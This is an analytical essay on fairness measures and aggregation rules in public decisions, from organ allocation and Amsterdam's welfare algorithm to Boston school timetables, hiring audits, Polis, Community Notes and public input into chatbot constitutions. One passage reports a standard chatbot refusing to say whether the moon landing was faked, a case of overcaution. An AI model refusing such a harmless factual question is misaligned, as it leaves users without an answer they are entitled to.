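Patients objected to this before the change took effect. In a February letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups complained that the board had acted without involving patients or explaining the change clearly, and despite the lung committee's unanimous opposition. Many of the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* repeat a template that the foundation supplied. According to the foundation, nearly 350 people had used it to comment before the deadline. Such a campaign shows that an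 organised group cares strongly about the issue, but it is weak evidence of what patients in general think.

Some individual comments are more informative. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a laboratory that tests whether donors and patients are compatible, noted that he had seen no simulation results for patients with many antibodies. Few donors are compatible with these patients, so they often need lungs from far away. Donna Appell of the Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network described the same problem for people with that rare disease, which causes severe bleeding and can destroy the lungs. They often need platelet transfusions, which can leave them with antibodies that rule out most donors.

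The University of Minnesota's lung transplant program supported efforts to reduce skipping but thought OPTN had too little evidence for this remedy. Infinite Legacy, an organ procurement organisation, suggested recording how often hospitals turn down a lung at the last minute, because it believed late refusals cause some of the skipping. LifeLink, which runs procurement organisations in Georgia, Florida and Puerto Rico, accepted the board's right to overrule the lung committee but wanted the board to explain why it had.

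OPTN expects the change to shorten journeys and improve compliance, but acknowledges that it will not end allocation out of sequence. It will be hard to tell whether the change has helped, because this skipping was already falling when the board voted. At a meeting in June 2026, a board member asked for public figures on skipping for each organ, partly to judge the lung change, but HRSA was still developing them (OPTN, 2026). Deaths will also be hard to interpret, because there are few in any one group of patients. The registry's representative warned that patients may also become sicker before their transplant, which would not appear in the death rate.

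The emergency rule expires in the first half of 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the board adopts or replaces it. The board could do either only after the comment period, so the higher weight was still temporary when that period ended.

### The kidney exercise

OPTN ran a similar exercise for kidneys from deceased donors between January and March 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reported that 431 people took part. Of these, 65 per cent worked in transplant hospitals, 10 per cent were patients, and 1 per cent belonged to the general public or other groups. Larkin repeated Alcorn's warning that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

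The questions were more concrete than those about lungs. Participants chose between a patient who could no longer have dialysis and one who lived a short drive from the donor hospital, rather than between urgency and efficiency. A few days after the start, OPTN added an instruction to imagine the other patient a very long flight away. Participants ranked the patient who could no longer have dialysis first and the nearby patient last.

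Larkin presented the results first with every person counted equally, which gave hospital professionals most of the influence, and then with the six groups counted equally. In the second version, about four people from the general public and other groups had as much influence as about 280 hospital professionals, so each of the four counted roughly 65 times as much as each professional. Neither version reliably shows what the public wants, and reweighting can't fix this when a group has only four members.

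The kidney committee had planned to propose a policy in 2023. When the board voted on lungs in November 2025, work on composite scores for other organs was on hold, and members discussed how their decision would affect restarting that work.

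## Statistical fairness rules in use: welfare checks, school timetables and hiring

Amsterdam tried to build a statistical fairness rule into its welfare system and tested the result on real applicants in 2023. The city had reason to be careful because, over six years, Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud after an algorithm drew up risk profiles of them. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

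### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review report republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city designed a program, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of real errors, and save 2.4 million euros a year.

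Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which included honest mistakes as well as fraud. It used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the features so that staff can see what raised a score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked the flag, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

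### The choice of a measure

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared each group's false positive share, which is the share of its members who were wrongly flagged. The figures in this table are for the city's original model and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
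|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city rejected the last one because it thought that measure was more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups.

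Equalising the false positive share, as the city chose to do, can still leave people with nothing to investigate more likely to be wrongly flagged in one group than in the other. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. The table implies that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14 per cent in both groups, the chance of a wrongful flag for these applicants would have been 26 per cent if they were Dutch and 35 per cent if they were not.

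### Reweighting the past

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a program, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

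To correct the model's bias by nationality, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records cover 600 people with Western nationalities, of whom 300 were worth investigating, and 400 people with non-Western nationalities, of whom 260 were. The overall rate is 56 per cent. A standard formula divides this rate by each group's rate, so a case worth investigating gets a weight of 0.56/0.50 = 1.12 if the person is in the Western group and 0.56/0.65 = 0.86 if they are in the non-Western group. For cases not worth investigating, the weights are 0.44/0.50 = 0.88 and 0.44/0.35 = 1.26. After weighting, the rate is 56 per cent in both groups, so using other features as a stand-in for nationality no longer improves the model's fit in training.

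On the old applications, this nearly closed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western nationals, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also grew. Lighthouse Reports calls the trade-off between the first two gaps mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility theorems do not prove this, because a program can sometimes narrow both gaps at once.

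Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equality between two large groups could hide unfairness to a smaller one, such as migrant women in certain postal districts. Checking every such combination would leave too few people in each to measure an error rate reliably.

### The live pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The program also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were correct about as often as theirs.

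The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about performance is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, which are based on counts supplied by the city. On bias, both accounts could be right. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the program wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The figure for women is 22 per cent higher, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the program were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A pilot of this size can raise suspicion of a moderate bias but can't prove it or rule it out.

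A more likely reason the program flagged too many people is that more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. If 7 per cent was also the true rate among new applicants, and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a risk of only about 9 per cent. Raising the threshold could have fixed the excess of flags, but not necessarily the reversed bias, which nobody has fully explained.

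The labels were also a problem because, as the city admitted, staff had used their own interpretation of what was worth investigating. If investigators had judged one group more harshly, the model would have learned to associate that group with more errors, and a fairness test based on the same judgments would have counted some wrongful flags as correct.

### The Participation Council

The first objections to Smart Check came from Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented the project to the council in late 2021, and after further meetings the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop it. The council wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the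 lack of democratic control. None of these early objections concerned error rates.

The 3 per cent figure leaves out honest mistakes, which the city also wanted to catch, partly because overpaid people can end up in debt. But the council's main point doesn't depend on that figure. A program can be wrong equally often in every group and still intrude on too many people for too little benefit. The city removed age and some other variables, which dealt with the part of the advice that data scientists could act on, and then went ahead with the pilot. Members of the elected city council learned of it only in the month it was due to start.

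Project manager Paul de Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the program did not discriminate. City councillors agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because the same objections applied to the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that the council had always said the old system discriminated too. It is fair to ask for a comparison between the program and the caseworkers, but it supports replacing them only if the program does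 better, and the pilot did not show that.

### Boston's school start times

Boston used both an opinion survey and a statistical equity goal to plan school start times. In the 1990s it had sorted its schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years but never did. By 2017, elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later, and many teenagers started earlier than doctors recommend. Starting high schools later meant starting many elementary schools earlier, unless the district paid for more buses.

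The district asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explained how they turned the ratings into a score. They rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least favourite as 0:

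preference = (rating − lowest rating)/(highest rating − lowest rating)

A parent's ratings of 7 for an 8:00 start, 4 for 9:30 and 1 for 7:15 become preferences of 1, 0.5 and 0. This rescaling stops people from gaining influence by giving extreme ratings, but it also means that a parent whose ratings run only from 4 to 5 counts as much as one for whom a 7:15 start would be a disaster. The district gave parents twice the weight of staff. The researchers added three imaginary parents with average views to every school to steady the results at schools with few answers.

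The district gave up on building a timetable that maximised the survey's average preference score and instead pursued broader goals, such as later starts for high schools. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but at one school with 76 responses, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Even a small rise in the average score required many more buses. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates, so a timetable based on the score would have reflected their families' views less reliably.

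### The equity aim and the plan of 2017

The model by Bertsimas and colleagues gives each goal a cost and looks for the timetable with the lowest weighted total. One way to include equity is to penalise the gap between two sets of schools:

equity cost = (average dislike in set 1 − average dislike in set 2)²

If the averages are 0.3 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.04. A timetable can bring it to zero by improving the second set's times or worsening the first set's. The other goals in the total are supposed to keep the first set's times from getting worse.

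In December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved the reform, and the district published a timetable that changed start times at 84 per cent of schools. Law professor Ellen Goodman reported in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that about 54 per cent of pupils in each major racial group would start between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, the highest share was 39 per cent, among white pupils.

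The figures for young children look quite different. At a public meeting described in GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017), Superintendent Tommy Chang said that 10 per cent of white, 27 per cent of Latino and 31 per cent of black elementary pupils started before 8 a.m. Under the plan, just under half of each group would. The plan would remove the racial gap by giving more children of every race an early start. Chang and committee members conceded that there was little research on how early starts affect young children.

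Chang also told parents that the plan would be more balanced because it did not use race. But Goodman wrote that the model had optimised for a smaller gap between white and minority pupils. Whichever account is right, the percentages were equal, and the groups the plan was supposed to help were still not persuaded.

### The protests and the withdrawal

Some schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. More than 80 people signed up to speak against the plan at one meeting, and over 8,000 signed a petition. The designers noticed that many of the protesters were white and from wealthier areas. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan. It argued in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times* that parents of color more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so a school day ending at 1:15 would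 be harder on them. Over two thirds of black and Latino elementary pupils would have had to start before 8 or after 9.

This is a strong objection to the district's statistic, which counted a 7:15 start as the same burden for every family. Measuring the burden properly would have required information about working hours and childcare, which the survey did not collect.

Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December, writing that they had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", as GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reported. The district kept the new bus routes, which had already taken 50 buses off the road and saved about 5 million dollars a year.

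The designers and their critics blamed different things. Bertsimas and colleagues regard the model as a way for officials to explore trade-offs, and its goals can include keeping schools close to their existing times. On that view, the district could have asked for a plan that changed school times less. Goodman agreed but pointed out that smaller changes would have meant less equity. Citizens for Public Schools (2018), an advocacy group, complained that officials had asked parents only for general opinions and had never shown them the changes under consideration.

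The survey missed this problem because it asked which times people liked, not how hard it would be to change the jobs and childcare they had arranged around the old ones. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have accepted the plan as better overall if they had understood its goals. Goodman was less sure, and suggested letting families try out a draft of the model to see how changing one school's time would affect others. Families could then at least have objected before the committee voted.

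### The four-fifths rule in hiring

American employers have had a statistical benchmark since 1978, when federal agencies adopted guidelines on tests and other selection procedures. An employer calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of that group's applicants who are selected. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

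Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply, and a program passes 120 men and 42 women to an interview. The rates are 30 and 21 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 21/30 = 0.70. The program would have to pass six more women to reach 0.8. A program with a low ratio can still be legal if the employer shows that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The calculation does not include applicants' qualifications, so a high ratio does not prove that the program is fair.

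The ratio can also mislead when most applicants pass or when there are few applicants. If 98 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.82 and the program meets the benchmark, although it rejects women ten times as often as men. If 6 of 20 men and 2 of 10 women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 1.

Hiring usually has several stages, so the result of an audit depends on which stages it covers. Two stages that each have a ratio of 0.85 meet the benchmark separately, but their combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which falls below it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) therefore examines the whole recruitment process at a public employment agency, using five years of real decisions. It notes that such independent evidence is rare for systems that public bodies use.

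### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer has to publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The ratios do not have to reach 0.8 or any other figure, so the law relies on publicity to put pressure on employers.

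For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no tool that it covers.

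The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because rejected applicants seldom know that a program scored them.

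Even a published audit may reveal little about a particular employer. Several employers can share one audit based on their combined data, so a tool could treat women badly at one firm without much effect on the combined results. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The ratios also exclude people who did not state their race or sex, although the auditor must report how many there were.

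### Missing data and limits on repairs

Some organisations that lack data on people's race guess it from their names and addresses. Wrong guesses tend to make bias look smaller than it is. If two groups are the same size and a random fifth of each is assigned to the other, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 6.

Since 1991, US federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to close a gap between groups. This rules out the separate thresholds that engineers would often choose to equalise error rates. The law is less settled on changing the training data, as Amsterdam did. That method applies one formula and one threshold to everyone, but data scientists still use group membership to set the weights. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that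 had discarded a promotion test because of its racial results. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that keeping the test would have made it liable for discrimination.

The legal pressure to look for gaps between groups has also weakened. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that excludes one group more than another can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing this doctrine a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules applying the doctrine to organisations that receive federal money.

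Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In May 2025 a federal judge let a case against the software company Workday proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, who say its screening tools disadvantaged them. The retreat mainly affects people who cannot afford a lawsuit or cannot get the figures to support one.

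European data protection rules restrict the use of especially sensitive information, including ethnic origin, religion and health, so an organisation may be unable to check whether its program is biased against an ethnic group. These restrictions do not cover nationality, sex or age, which helps to explain why Amsterdam could test for bias involving them. The city still could not give journalists individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for the city to run and received only totals.

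The EU's AI Act makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools and programs that assess eligibility for public benefits, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Developers still choose which fairness measure to use. Under the original Act, most rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for hiring and benefits systems to December 2027 at the latest, and extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use systems built by others.

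## Platforms that look for agreement across groups: Polis, Community Notes and rules for chatbots

Boston averaged families' ratings of school start times, and an average can be high even if one group of families strongly dislikes the result. Some online platforms instead use a bridging rule, an aggregation rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. X uses one to decide which corrections appear under posts, and the AI company Anthropic has used another to choose principles for a chatbot.

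### How Polis ranks statements

On the website Polis, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by other people. The software arranges the votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement. Principal components analysis then reduces the columns to two while keeping as much of the variation as possible. This puts everyone on a flat map where people who vote alike are close together. K-means clustering divides the map into groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the middle of its members, and repeating until the groups stop changing. The groups depend only on votes, so nobody has to state a party, age or religion.

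Polis scores each statement by its group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

Suppose the software finds a group of 700 people and a group of 300.

| | Group A (700) | Group B (300) | Total in favour | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 30% | 755 | 0.29 |
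| Statement 2 | 70% | 70% | 700 | 0.49 |

Statement 1 has 55 more supporters, but statement 2 ranks higher because most people in both groups agree with it.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a different bridging rule, which ranks each statement by its lowest level of agreement in any group. The two rules can produce different rankings. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 50 per cent in the other has a GAC of 0.45, higher than the 0.42 of a statement with 65 per cent support in both. The 2023 paper's rule ranks the statement with even support higher, because its lowest level of agreement is 65 per cent rather than 50. The GAC also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 80 per cent support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so a fixed cut-off becomes stricter as the number of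 groups rises.

Organisers can also use Polis to find out where people disagree. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the software measures how much more likely a group's members are than everyone else to cast a particular vote. In the table, members of group A are about three times as likely as members of group B to agree with statement 1. In Taiwan, the consultation project vTaiwan used Polis to ask about AI regulation and found five opinion groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how the organisers then built a live discussion around the statements that divided people. The online votes guided the discussion but did not decide the policy.

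### How Community Notes decides what to show

In X's Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A program, rather than an editor, uses these ratings to decide which notes appear, so the decision is automated but based on opinions. The program originally used a simple majority and switched to a bridging rule on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

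The rule comes from *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper named after the program's original title. It uses matrix factorisation, a technique that film sites have used to guess how a customer would rate a film. The formula predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this user is. The user's position on a scale of opinion is fᵤ, and the note's position on the same scale is fₙ. What remains is iₙ, the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it. The program finds all these numbers together by making the following total as small as possible:

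Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²)

The last two terms are penalties that keep the numbers small unless the ratings provide good evidence for larger ones. To appear under a post, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum number of ratings.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all users are equally lenient, and they belong to two camps with positions of 1 and −1. Eighty people from the first camp rate a note as helpful, and twenty from the second rate it as not helpful. Its average rating is 0.8. Ignoring the penalties, the formula has to predict 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second:

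0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

This gives iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5, so the note does not appear. Another note averages 0.7 in both camps, which gives iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0, so it can appear even though its overall average is lower.

X uses only one scale of opinion "to avoid overfitting", according to company documentation quoted in *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Overfitting means treating chance patterns in the data as real. But one scale can miss other disagreements. If it separates left from right, a note that city dwellers of both parties like and rural people of both parties dislike could appear to have broad support.

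### Few notes, mostly late

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X publishes about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. The penalty on iₙ is a large part of the reason. If a note has k ratings, and they exceed what the rest of the formula predicts by an average of r, then approximately:

iₙ = r × k/(k + 9)

A note with 100 ratings needs an r of at least 0.44 to reach 0.40, and a note with ten ratings needs at least 0.76. This stops a few enthusiasts from publishing a note by themselves, but many good notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the program's other main conditions and fell short only on iₙ. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44 per cent got no ratings from qualified volunteers after the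 first day.

Laprevotte cites studies in which notes, once they appeared, reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. But notes have historically appeared after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement had already occurred. A note that halves the remaining 20 per cent prevents only a tenth of total engagement, and most proposed notes never appear. This fits another study Laprevotte cites, which found that the gradual introduction of the program did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

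Since July 2025, X has let people use AI programs to write notes, which human volunteers then rate. This produces more notes, but there are too few ratings. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, reported publishing 6 per cent of proposed notes. It decided not to expand the system to more countries because it judged the system too slow and too easy to manipulate.

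Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes X has already published. The rule compares notes on eight measures, including support and opposition from each camp. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, it published 75 per cent of the notes that X did, plus 35,945 others. Raters sampled from Community Notes volunteers judged the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's system published. For notes that both systems published, the new rule was typically only 0.9 hours faster.

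The new rule also removes an oddity in X's formula, which is not monotonic. A volunteer who marks a note as helpful can unintentionally keep it from appearing, because iₙ works like an average and a mildly favourable rating can lower it. For example, if a note is exactly at 0.40 and the next rating exceeds the prediction by only 0.3, the note falls below the threshold.

People can also distort the results on purpose. In simulations cited by Laprevotte, a coordinated group making up 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Other research found that accounts could get notes published by pretending to be on opposite sides and then agreeing. Any bridging rule that estimates people's views from their votes has this weakness, because a false voting record looks the same as a sincere one. X has extra defences, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together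 and collecting more ratings before a note's status settles. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) leaves these out of its analysis of manipulation, so attacks that work on the basic formula may be harder on X.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company did not track it. They also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI after problems with the data in a pilot.

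The researchers started the exercise with 21 of their own statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing rules. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275. Huang and colleagues think their own 21 made little difference because participants added so many. Moderation probably mattered more, since it removed three quarters of what people wrote. For example, the researchers excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. That was a sensible reason to leave the statement out of the training, but doing so also removed an opinion about what such systems should be able to do.

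Polis found two opinion groups, with about 65 and 35 per cent of the participants. The researchers ranked the statements by GAC and went down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's standard constitution (its list of rules). The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85 per cent support in both groups. Because the length of Anthropic's document determined the cut-off, a longer document would have let in more contested ideas.

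There were also too few votes to justify a cut-off with three decimal places. Even if every vote had been on the 275 remaining statements, each would have received only about 139 on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. An estimate from 50 votes can easily be wrong by 10 percentage points, so chance must have determined whether some borderline statements got in.

The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the chatbot produces pairs of answers, and a language model uses a principle from the constitution to choose between them. These choices train the chatbot to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Huang and colleagues considered weighting the principles by GAC but did not, so one that barely passed the cut-off has the same status as one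 that nearly everybody supported. They also left it to the model to handle conflicts between principles.

### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

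The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. People who talked to both found them about equally helpful but rated the standard model slightly more harmless, equivalent to it winning 53 per cent of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

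On a test that compares a model's answers with American opinion polls, the model trained on the public's rules matched every political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. One explanation is that many of those rules called for impartiality, and the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may want a chatbot to say something different from what they think themselves, so comparing its answers with their opinions is a poor way to check whether it follows their wishes.

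These comparisons show that the constitution changed the model, mostly in the expected direction, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how reliably the model follows any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained on constitutions.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, and a third were in the United States. The researchers did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

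To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document. Its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the document matches participants' views. OpenAI had already trained the model on human preferences, and that training could explain the agreement instead.

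The researchers looked for changes to the document that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Nobody asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

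OpenAI's list of changes, reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), includes a clarification about political persuasion. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and many wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal at the time. It considered large-scale political targeting too risky and said that erotica needed more research and safeguards.

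The decision on political targeting is easy to defend. Participants judged one answer at a time, and nobody can tell from one tailored message how millions of them would affect an election. But the decision also shows that OpenAI put its own judgment above the survey when participants wanted something it thought dangerous. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibit using its products to create individualised campaign messages for distribution.

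### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank statements that people submit, and participants vote without discussing their reasons. The Habermas Machine, built mainly at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements for a group to consider. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

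Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The program combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. Participants then rank the top statements themselves, criticise the winner, and rank a new set of statements that takes their criticism into account.

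In one experiment, a member of each group wrote statements to compete with the machine's and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human writers were trained amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions.

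Participants' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so the statements themselves seem to have had an effect.

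When participants disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first group statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, based on where each text fell between "agree" and "disagree". This is good evidence that the machine did not just repeat the majority's view, although participants moved towards the majority on balance. Because the weights are averages, a particular minority could still get less than its share. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a voting rule meant to guarantee minorities some influence.

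The predicted rankings raise a problem from the statistical approach, which is that predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the machine, argues that they should be equally accurate for everyone. A language model may interpret non-standard English less accurately, and it would then make more errors when predicting the votes of people who write that way. Someone would have to compare error rates between groups before trusting the machine to combine their opinions fairly.

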